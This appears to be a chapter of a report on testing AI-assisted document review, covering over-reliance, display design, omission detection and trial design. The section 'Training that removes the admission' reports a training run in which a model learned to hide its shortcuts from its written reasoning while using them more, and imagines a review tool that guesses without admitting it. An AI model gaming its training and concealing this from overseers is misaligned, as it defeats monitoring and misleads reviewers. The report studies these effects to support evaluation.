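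Other displays also brought no significant gain. Showing the overall verdict with a confidence figure, but without evidence or reasoning, made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Search results without selected quotes had little effect. Showing people two AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", did not make them over-rely on the AI but did not help them either, possibly because there was twice as much text to read.

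Evidence alone may have worked because it left the conclusion to the reviewer. The AI could find the right quote and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so a reviewer who saw only the quote would get its help without being misled by the verdict. The researchers offer this as a possibility, since they judged the AI only by its verdict and did not check each piece of evidence. The effort of checking may also matter. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less work than solving the task alone. A short quote with a link may be easier to check than a chain of reasoning.

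The advantage of evidence also depends on how often the AI is right. At the rates in the table, the display with verdicts would produce better decisions if the AI were right on more than about 74% of the cases that people saw:

Gain from verdicts when the AI is right = 86 − 79.3 = 6.7 points

Loss from verdicts when the AI is wrong = 64 − 45 = 19 points

Break-even share of right verdicts = 19 ÷ (19 + 6.7) = 74%

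The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of those routed to reviewers. Routing gives reviewers the cases where the AI's verdict is least reliable, so a display that works well on ordinary cases may do badly on routed ones. This assumes that people would treat the verdicts the same way on easier cases.

The researchers next collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotes, so that they could take majority votes. With these people judging the 280 routed sentences, accuracy on the whole set rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. But people who had taken part before could join this round, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

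A later round supports that explanation. Unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% as people gained experience. On the routed sentences, the evidence did not measurably improve practised reviewers' accuracy. When they saw the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, their accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.0%. With routing, accuracy on the whole set was 90.3% when reviewers had no help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output. All three were more accurate than the AI alone, so routing was still useful.

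These experiments strongly suggest that a display that helps new reviewers may not help experienced ones. They don't establish that evidence without a verdict is best for every tool. The sentences and the AI are old, and the reviewers were online workers rather than professional fact-checkers. All the displays made people slower, and search results alone slowed them most. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's verdicts.

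### Asking for the reviewer's judgment first

Showing the tool's answer only after reviewers have recorded their own may protect them from bad advice, but it may also make them reluctant to change a wrong first answer.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested both possibilities with trainee teachers in China. The trainees read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's 12 recommendations contained a deliberate error. One group answered before seeing each recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first.

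| | Judgment first | Advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Right after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Fully copied misleading advice | 25.8% | 46.8% |

Judging before seeing the advice protected people from bad advice. It slightly lowered accuracy when the advice was good, but that difference was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the results imply that if 90% of the advice were good, overall accuracy would be 64.0% when people judged first and 63.3% when they saw the advice first. Seeing the advice first would be slightly better if more than about 94% of the advice were good. The experiment was too small to rule out a larger loss after good advice. It also used an answer key written by a panel of experts, although classroom decisions often have more than one defensible answer.

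A dermatology study, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (2026), found a similar effect of order. An earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, the study's lead author explains that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians generally resisted the AI's mistakes better than lay people, but they also deferred more when the AI's answer and explanation came first.

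In a medical trial, however, asking doctors for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's brought no overall benefit. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, and that difference was significant. The AI alone scored 87%, so the doctors had more to gain from following it than the trainee teachers had from following advice that was wrong half the time.

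In a sample of the trial's cases where the AI saw the doctor's answer before giving its own, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the figure was 3%. Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI was anchoring on the doctor's answer. A reviewer could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation, so the office should save the reviewer's first answer without sending it to the tool.

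A less disruptive option is to show advice only when it contradicts the reviewer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this with people comparing faces. They kept a right first answer 84% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, but kept a wrong first answer only 41% of the time when right advice contradicted it. Their overall performance, however, was not significantly different from that of people who saw the advice in the usual way.

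Asking people to think first may also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three similar methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. An extra step won't necessarily make reviewers think harder, particularly if they learn to enter a quick guess just to see the tool's answer.

### What to record when testing a display

Overall accuracy is not enough to choose between displays. Suppose the office tests two of them on 100 documents, and the tool is right about 80:

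| | Verdict with a percentage | Quotes without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions when the tool was right (of 80) | 76 | 68 |
| Right decisions when the tool was wrong (of 20) | 6 | 14 |
| All right decisions (of 100) | 82 | 82 |
| Files opened when the tool was wrong (of 20) | 5 | 15 |
| Minutes per document | 9 | 12 |
| Reviewers' average confidence in their decisions | 91% | 84% |

The two displays produce the same accuracy, but they would perform differently with a better or worse tool. If the tool were right on only 60 of the 100 documents and reviewers behaved the same way, they would make 69 right decisions with the percentage and 79 with the quotes. If it were right on 90, they would make about 89 with the percentage and 84 with the quotes. The office will see this difference only if it splits decisions by whether the tool was right.

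The office should record how reviewers check the tool's answers, using the software's logs as well as reviewers' own accounts. Useful measures include whether reviewers opened the cited page, how long they spent on it, and whether they searched elsewhere in the file. The office should report these separately for right and wrong answers, because checking less saves time when the tool is right but lets errors through when it is wrong. Opening a page doesn't prove that the reviewer understood it, so the office still needs to measure accuracy.

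If reviewers are equally accurate with two displays, an office can choose between them based on review time. In the example, reviewers take three minutes longer per document with quotes than with the percentage and reach the same accuracy, so the office might prefer the percentage if it expects the tool to remain reliable.

Reviewers should also state how confident they are in each final decision, because a display can change their confidence without changing their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer. After they also saw an explanation, their confidence was higher but their accuracy was almost unchanged, at 48.8%.

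The office can compare reviewers' average confidence with their accuracy, as it can for the tool. In Yan's experiment, average confidence after misleading advice was about 70% in both groups, but the group that judged first was right 53.5% of the time and the other group 37.3%. If the office asked for a second opinion only when a reviewer felt unsure, it would miss many of the mistakes made after misleading advice.

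## When clean or confident outputs hide doubt

Reviewers can respond only to doubt they can see. Suppose a delivery note in the invented office's files records that the goods arrived "on or about" 3 March, "according to the driver". If the tool reports only "Delivered 3 March", reviewers can't see that the date is approximate or that it came from the driver, and adding a percentage or shading later won't restore those details.

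### Summaries that drop qualifications

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the research papers or abstracts they summarised. It looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping a quantity (so that a result about some patients becomes one about "patients"), changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. The table shows, for each of three models, how many of its summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Twenty of the original abstracts had one.

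| Instruction to the model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 34 | 50 | 65 |
| Summarise step by step | 37 | 50 | 75 |
| Summarise and avoid inaccuracies | 46 | 56 | 80 |

Asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse. The models varied widely, and summaries by three versions of Claude were not significantly broader than the originals.

The researchers also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with summaries written by experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries, but the ratio of percentages is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 40% of the expert summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, 76% of the AI summaries would.

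Some broad conclusions are justified, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence supported them. The change still matters to a reviewer, whose job is to judge what the document says. However, the models they tested are old, and evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found nothing invented or distorted in 75 answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about cancer research papers. The answers did omit information, and different models tended to omit the same information, so comparing two models' answers might not reveal the omission.

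Some recent models add qualifications instead. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from scientific papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra often added doubts that the paragraph did not support. When the researchers asked only for polishing, none of the models did this. An office should therefore test its tool with the exact instructions it will use.

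*Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark of medical text, measures separately whether a rewritten text keeps an uncertain statement at all and whether it keeps the same level of uncertainty. Multiplying the two gives the share of qualifications that survive:

Qualifications kept = share of qualified statements retained × share of those with their uncertainty intact

Suppose the office's files contain 50 qualified statements. The summaries include 40 of them, and 24 of those keep their original uncertainty.

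Qualifications kept = (40 ÷ 50) × (24 ÷ 40) = 48%

The office should report the two kinds of loss separately. Ten statements are missing from the summaries, but the other 16 losses may be more dangerous because the summaries present uncertain statements as facts.

Counting words such as "may" and "possibly" takes less effort but is less reliable. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarising video transcripts mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. Counting only formal hedges would have missed most of the loss. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) offers questions about meaning instead, such as whether a summary presents a preliminary finding as an established fact.

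### Omissions that automated checks overlook

A supplier may use an AI judge to check the tool's output. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such judges on medical notes that AI tools draft from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. In 298 pairs, one note lacked a fact from the consultation, such as a drug allergy. In the other 202, one note contained an added or altered fact.

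The researchers tested eight simple judge designs and measured how often each rated the flawed note below the correct version, counting ties as half. The designs scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts but 50% to 63% on omissions, where guessing would score 50%. Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a judge can compare an added sentence with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to compare. The AI peer reviewers in Litvak's benchmark had a similar weakness.

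In practice a judge sees one note, without a correct twin. Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. They did this in two ways, with a series of separate steps and with a single long prompt. The last column below shows what a clean result would mean if 10% of notes had an omission:

| Check | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged | Chance of an omission after a clean result |
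|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10% |
| Best simple judge that gave scores | 8.3% | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Listing facts in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 7.9% |
| Listing facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 7.0% |

A reviewer learns almost nothing about omissions from a clean result from the simple judge. Even a clean result from the best check lowers the chance of an omission only from 10% to 7%. Neither improved method could reliably detect that a fact's main statement was missing when the note repeated the fact elsewhere.

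The exact rates depend on the model and its settings. The simple judges answered without reasoning first. In a smaller test with a different family of models, one design flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and fewer than 4% of complete ones, but that family was also much better at detecting additions than omissions. People may not share this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors.

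An office can test whether its reviewers or its automated check notice omissions by giving them tool output with known facts removed. It must first confirm that each fact is gone. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of their attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact was still there or the edited note no longer read naturally.

### Three meanings of "no problems found"

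A reviewer who sees only a green tick or "No problems found" can't tell whether the tool checked the document and found it sound, did not check it, or could not check it.

One judge that Fox and colleagues used in their own work was instructed that "omissions are NOT errors", so when it passed an incomplete note, the pass meant only that it had not checked for omissions. Deleting the instruction did not improve detection, which went from 16.4% to 13.1%, but telling the judge to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings. A buyer should therefore ask which problems a tool explicitly checks for, because a tool that doesn't exclude a problem may still not check for it.

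Software can also turn unfinished work into approval. In the court study, it marked any requirement that a student had not reached as satisfied.

Other problems are impossible for a tool to detect. It can't verify a signature on an illegible scan or compare an invoice with a contract that nobody uploaded. Suppose the office's tool leaves 865 of the 1,000 documents unflagged, and ten of those are faulty. The tool could read 800 of the 865 in full, and four of these are faulty. The other 65 had attachments it couldn't read, and six of these are faulty.

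Error rate among documents it could read = 4 ÷ 800 = 0.5%

Error rate among documents it could not read in full = 6 ÷ 65 = 9.2%

The overall rate of 1.2% hides a group of documents that reviewers should read themselves. The tool should therefore report a separate status for each requirement, with the pages it examined. The office can test this by removing or blurring a necessary page in documents the tool correctly passed, then counting how many the tool still passes.

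### Approval that raises confidence

A clean result can also change how sure reviewers are of a judgment they have already made. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents assessed mammograms of 223 breasts on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. At least four weeks later, they saw the images again with their first answers and the output of an AI tool.

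| Out of 2,230 readings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the rating | 216 | 9.7% |
| Became more confident | 372 | 16.7% |
| Became less confident | 57 | 2.6% |
| Changed confidence but not the rating | 325 | 14.6% |

The share of readings made with high confidence, at least 4 out of 5, rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, but exact agreement with a panel of two experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. The residents did get better at recognising the more suspicious cases. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 to 82.3% of the breasts that the experts had rated that highly, up from 72.0%.

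For each change, residents chose one of three reasons. When only their confidence had changed, they said in 83.4% of cases that they trusted the AI over their initial judgment, and in 5.5% that it had highlighted a finding they had overlooked. Of these 325 changes, 200 followed a "no findings" result. The software had examined only two-dimensional images, while the residents also had three-dimensional ones, so "no findings" did not cover everything they could see.

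The study did not record whether the residents looked carefully at the images again. They could not select "I looked again and still agree" as a reason, so some may have chosen trust in the AI for lack of a better option. Like the study of physicians using CORA, this one had no control group that took a second look without AI.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable, because an accurate, independent tool's agreement is evidence that the reviewer is right. To test whether the increase is justified, the office can record reviewers' confidence before and after they see the tool's result, then check their accuracy on the cases where confidence rose. If their average confidence on 200 documents rises from 75% to 90% but they are right about only 150, the tool has made them overconfident. The test should also include a group that takes a second look without the tool.

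### Training that removes the admission

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run that penalized shortcuts, which were ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task. The penalty accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

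*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This comparison supports Google's view that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. The figures come from a small run that was not part of any released model, so they do not show how common the problem is in products.

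A supplier could cause a similar problem in a review assistant by training it on reviewers' ratings. If reviewers mark down answers that mention an unreadable page, the tool may learn to leave out the admission and guess. The office can check for this with files that contain a known obstacle. Suppose it gives two versions of a tool 100 files that each have an unreadable page:

| | Old version | New version |
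|---|---|---|
| Guesses what the page contains | 40 | 40 |
| Admits that it guessed | 30 | 10 |
| Guesses without admitting it | 10 | 30 |

The new version guesses as often as the old one but admits it only a third as often, so reviewers have lost most of the warnings. Anyone who counted only admissions would wrongly conclude that guessing had fallen by two-thirds.

### Measuring the doubt that reviewers never see

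Repeated sampling can reveal doubt that a single answer hides. If 11 of 20 answers are "sound" and nine are "faulty", displaying only the majority answer hides the split, much as a majority label hides disagreement among experts. An office could measure how often this happens:

Hidden-doubt rate = doubtful cases shown without any sign of doubt ÷ all doubtful cases

In the earlier routing example, the tool had less than 80% confidence on 150 documents and was wrong on 63 of them. If the screen showed a percentage, hedge or warning for only 45 of the 150, the hidden-doubt rate would be 105 ÷ 150, or 70%. The office should also count how many of the 63 mistakes were among the 105 documents that showed none of these.

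This rate is a proposal, but researchers have developed the parts it needs. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that extracts hedges from a model's answers, including informal ones such as "sounds familiar". Detecting a hedge is not enough, because the hedge may express the wrong amount of doubt. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), nine models, most of them small, chose phrases to describe simulated predictions. They usually chose the same phrase for the same numbers, but the phrases often did not match the size of the numbers. The models were worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was than how likely an event was.

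The hidden-doubt rate misses mistakes that the tool makes with full confidence every time. To find these, the office needs to pick unflagged cases at random and have them reviewed in full by someone who doesn't know the tool passed them.

Estimated errors among unflagged cases = error rate in the sample × number of unflagged cases

Researchers already use audits of this kind. Worledge and colleagues examined judgments that the court had already granted, and Fox and colleagues report at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial tools. But a small audit can find no errors even when some exist. If ten of the office's 865 unflagged documents are faulty, a random sample of 100 has about a 29% chance of containing none of them. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. With 100 cases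 that is 3%, or about 26 of the 865 documents.

The office could also test whether polished writing makes reviewers less careful. It would prepare two versions of the same output, one in fluent paragraphs and the other in plain notes, with the same claims, qualifications, errors and citations. The citations must match because one that seems to support a wrong answer can mislead reviewers by itself. Each reviewer would receive one version at random, and the office would compare the two groups on the errors they caught, their confidence when wrong and the time they took.

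The closest experiments measure people's impressions rather than the errors they catch. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred an AI-edited research abstract, compared with 27% to 28% each for the human-written and AI-generated versions. This preference appeared only when participants knew how each abstract was produced, so it may be due more to the label than to the writing.

### Too many warnings

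If an assistant shows every doubt, reviewers may stop reading warnings that seldom matter. OpenAI made its code reviewer less sensitive for this reason, and some participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment dismissed the shading of uncertain words as noise.

Liao and colleagues measured excess caveats by counting, per 100 words, the qualifications that had no support in the material the model was given. In paragraphs analysing results, the rate was 0.04 in the original text and 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's revisions. Two doctoral students checked 60 of the added qualifications, drawn from three models, against the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong, and disagreed about the other five. An office that measures only the share of qualifications kept would miss this problem, so it should also count unsupported additions.

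Four other doctoral students rated GPT-6 Astra's heavily qualified paragraphs 5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.75 for versions it had only polished, although they answered every comprehension question correctly for both. AI reviewers, by contrast, lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10 when Liao and colleagues removed only the unsupported qualifications. Some of that drop may reflect lost content, but a supplier that used AI judges to improve its tool could end up rewarding caveats that human readers don't need.

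To find out whether extra warnings help, the office can randomly assign reviewers to a version with few warnings or one with many, using the same documents. Suppose the first version gives 60 warnings, of which 30 point to real errors, and reviewers follow up 90% of those. The second gives 300 warnings, of which 45 point to real errors, but reviewers follow up only half of them.

Errors found with few warnings = 30 × 90% = 27

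Errors found with many warnings = 45 × 50% = 22.5

Break-even follow-up rate = 27 ÷ 45 = 60%

Reviewers find more errors with the version that gives more warnings only if they follow up more than 60% of the warnings that point to an error. The test has to run long enough for reviewers to get used to the warnings, since they may read every one on the first day and few of them a month later. It should also record how much time reviewers spend on the 255 warnings that did not point to an error.

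## Designing the study and monitoring the tool in use

If the invented office's recall rises after it buys an assistant, the cause may be the assistant, a new training course or a month of easy documents. The study's design determines which of these explanations the office can rule out.

### Five ways to compare

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of the tool alone | The tool's own recall and false alarms on known cases | Reveals nothing about how reviewers respond |
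| Same reviewers with and without the tool, after a break | How the tool changes each reviewer's decisions | Reviewers know it is a test and may remember cases |
| Parallel randomised groups | The tool's effect on comparable reviewers | Needs many reviewers |
| Live trial | The effect in real work, including later consequences | Reviewers may ignore their assignment, and many errors stay hidden |
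| Before-and-after comparison | Whether results changed | Anything else that changed at the same time |

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* benchmarked software alone on 13,896 stored mammography examinations, which included 1,254 cancers. At a threshold that matched the first radiologist's specificity of 97.6%, the software found 68.3% of the cancers and the radiologist found 68.6%. Such a benchmark is easy to repeat whenever the supplier changes the tool, but it can't show whether a radiologist using the software would find more cancers than either did alone.

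Researchers often test a tool by having the same people read the same cases with and without it. The FDA has required this *multi-reader multi-case* design for evaluating products before sale, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. Readers see the cases in random order, often with at least a month between two readings of the same case to make them less likely to remember it. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, each reader judged half the cases with AI and half without, then did the reverse a month later. The aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues used the same arrangement and kept readers unaware of the design and the mix of cases.

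Swapping the order matters because people improve with practice. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, all four readers worked first without AI and then with it six weeks later, so any improvement could have come from the software or from having done the task before. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found breaks of one week to six months, and four studies with no break, in which readers revised their first answers after seeing the AI's.

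In a study with parallel groups, such as the law students in the court study, nobody sees a case twice, so reviewers can't be influenced by remembering it. A before-and-after comparison is the easiest design to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret because other things can change at the same time. For example, software projects reached decisions faster after adopting AI reviewers, but much else about the projects was changing too. If an office has to give everyone the tool eventually, it can introduce it to one team at a time in random order and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting during the same months.

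### What to randomise

The office could randomly assign either documents or reviewers to the tool. If it assigns documents, every reviewer works both with and without the tool, so differences in skill largely cancel out. But reviewers may learn from the tool what to look for and then look for it in the unassisted documents too, which would make the tool's benefit look smaller.

Reviewers may also resist going without the tool. In METR's second experiment, which randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, some developers were less likely to finish the tasks without AI, and one finished none of them. Assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI would reduce selection among tasks. METR expects that it would also drive away more people who dislike working without AI and make a real effect harder to detect. METR's other options include shorter experiments with higher pay,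 and fixed tasks that the researchers choose.

The office should analyse each document in its assigned group, even if the reviewer ignored the tool or used it without permission. Moving documents between groups afterwards would bring back the selection bias that random assignment removes.

Fatigue and learning can also distort the result. In Evans and colleagues' laboratory session, radiologists read 100 mammograms in about three hours, far more intensively than they had read the same cases in the clinic. If reviewers always used the tool in the morning, a study could not separate the tool's effect from the effect of being fresh, so the order of work with and without the tool should be random. The benefit may also change as reviewers gain practice, so the office should report results from the first and last weeks separately.

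A tight time limit favours whichever method is faster, especially if the software counts unfinished items as approved, as it did in the court study. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable link between time limits and people's thresholds for reporting rare targets, but the tasks with strict limits may have differed in other ways, such as having fewer items to search. The safest choice is to give reviewers their ordinary workload and record what they don't finish.

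### How many documents a study needs

Suppose the office fears that the assistant will lower recall from 80% to 76%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, is:

Faulty documents per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

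Faulty documents per group = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1824) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,680

Only one document in 20 is faulty, so each group needs about 33,600 documents from the office's normal workload. At 1,000 documents a month, filling both groups would take more than five years. A rise in recall from 80% to 90% would be much easier to detect, requiring about 200 faulty documents per group, or 4,000 from the normal workload. A small study that finds "no significant fall in recall" may therefore have had little chance of detecting one.

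These figures assume that every decision is independent. In practice, a careful reviewer catches more errors than a careless one, so decisions by the same person resemble each other. The *intraclass correlation* measures the resemblance. It is 0 if decisions by the same reviewer are no more alike than decisions by different reviewers, and 1 if each reviewer catches either everything or nothing. If the office assigns whole reviewers to each group, it has to multiply the sample by:

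Inflation factor = 1 + (faulty documents per reviewer − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 42 faulty documents per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 41 × 0.05 = 3.05. Each group then needs 5,124 faulty documents and 122 reviewers. Giving each reviewer more documents has diminishing returns. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of documents from one reviewer provides only as much information as 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 independent ones, so each group needs at least 84 reviewers.

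Few offices have that many reviewers, which is a strong reason to have each reviewer work both with and without the tool. Differences in how careful reviewers generally are then cancel out, although the tool may still help some reviewers more than others.

Decisions also cluster by document, as repeated runs on the same code did in Kwon's study. If ten reviewers read the same 20 faulty documents, the study has 200 decisions but only 20 distinct errors. The analysis has to allow for clustering by both reviewer and document if the office wants to generalise to new reviewers and new documents.

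### Adding more errors to the sample

An *enriched* sample contains more errors than ordinary work. If half the documents are faulty, each group in the example needs 3,360 documents instead of 33,600.

Enriching a test set with cancers does little harm when testing software alone. About 9% of the examinations in the Norwegian benchmark showed cancer, but software that scores each examination separately against a fixed threshold gives it the same score however many of the others are cancers. Human readers, however, adjust to how often they see cancer. In the laboratory session run by Evans and colleagues, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that someone in their practice had missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to a reader who expected cancers.

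Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted by about 0.05 standard deviations more for each additional percentage point between the two rates of targets. This suggests that a sample with 20% faulty documents would distort behaviour less than one with 50%, and it would still need only a quarter as many documents as a sample of ordinary work. However, the estimate comes from gaps of 25 to 48 points, so it is only a rough guide to smaller gaps.

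Enriching both groups equally does not remove the problem. If the assistant helps mainly by stopping reviewers from giving up too soon when errors are rare, an enriched test won't show that benefit, because nobody gives up too soon in it. The office can recalculate precision for its real error rate, but it can't calculate how reviewers would have behaved at that rate. Readers in the lung-screening study were told that the sample contained extra cancers, but not how many. Withholding the number makes it harder for readers to match their answers to it, but doesn't make the test feel like ordinary work. Enriched samples are best for comparing versions of a tool or display, and the result needs a check at the ordinary error rate before the office relies on it.

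### The Swedish mammography trial

Some missed errors are discovered later. In breast screening, a missed cancer may show up as an *interval cancer*, meaning one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues made interval cancers the main outcome of a trial of AI-supported screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

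The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. The detection rates in the first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

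| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. Gommers and colleagues set the margin at 20%, so the AI group's rate of interval cancers had to be demonstrably less than 1.2 times the standard group's. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.2, so the AI-supported method passed.

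The same confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless presented the result as a 12% reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a difference of 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The estimate is imprecise, even with more than 100,000 women in the trial, because interval cancers are rare: the rates imply only about 82 with AI and 93 without it.

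The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs care. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found:

Sensitivity with AI = 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, so most of the gain came from extra detections. The next screening might have found some of those cancers in time, and others might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which are more likely to stay harmless. Some interval cancers are new tumours that no reader could have seen, but random assignment should have spread these about evenly between the groups.

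AI-supported reading also cut the radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44.2%. The trial is strong evidence that this saving did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but it can't separate the effect of the software's marks from the effect of how the software allocated radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average detection rate across this trial and two others but advises against using it, because the three tested different workflows.

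Waiting for errors to surface takes years. The trial enrolled its last participant in December 2022, more than three years before the results appeared. To check safety sooner, the researchers ran an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and that the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. An office could plan a similar early check on the errors reviewers catch while it waits for complaints and appeals.

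By the time such results arrive, the tool may have changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version from the Swedish trial with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but was no better on interval cancers. An update like this can change which examinations only one radiologist reads, so the trial's result may not apply exactly to the newer version.

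### The peer-review trial at ICML 2026

A trial of real work is also hard to interpret if the two groups end up working in similar ways. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested two policies at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

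From the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the researchers randomly chose 1,686 and moved them to reviewers under the ban. Separately, they randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one policy or the other, and found 940 papers with at least one review from each group. Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for the paper's quality.

The policies made almost no difference to decisions or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews of papers under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. The senior reviewers overseeing these reviews rated them slightly higher in the comparison between papers, but not in the comparison within papers. Nobody measured the reviews' accuracy or timed the reviewers, although 76.3% of surveyed reviewers who had used a language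 model said it saved them time.

Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, while 91.5% of those under the permissive policy had used one. The groups therefore differed in use by about 69 percentage points instead of 100, which dilutes any effect:

Effect of the policy = effect of using a model × difference in use between the groups

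If using a model raised a reviewer's score by 0.10, the trial would show an average difference of 0.069. Dividing the observed result by 0.69 corrects for this if the policy affects scores only through use and nobody uses a model because of the ban. In the comparison within papers, the difference in scores was 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. The correction widens the interval to about −0.10 to 0.10, which is still narrow on a six-point scale.

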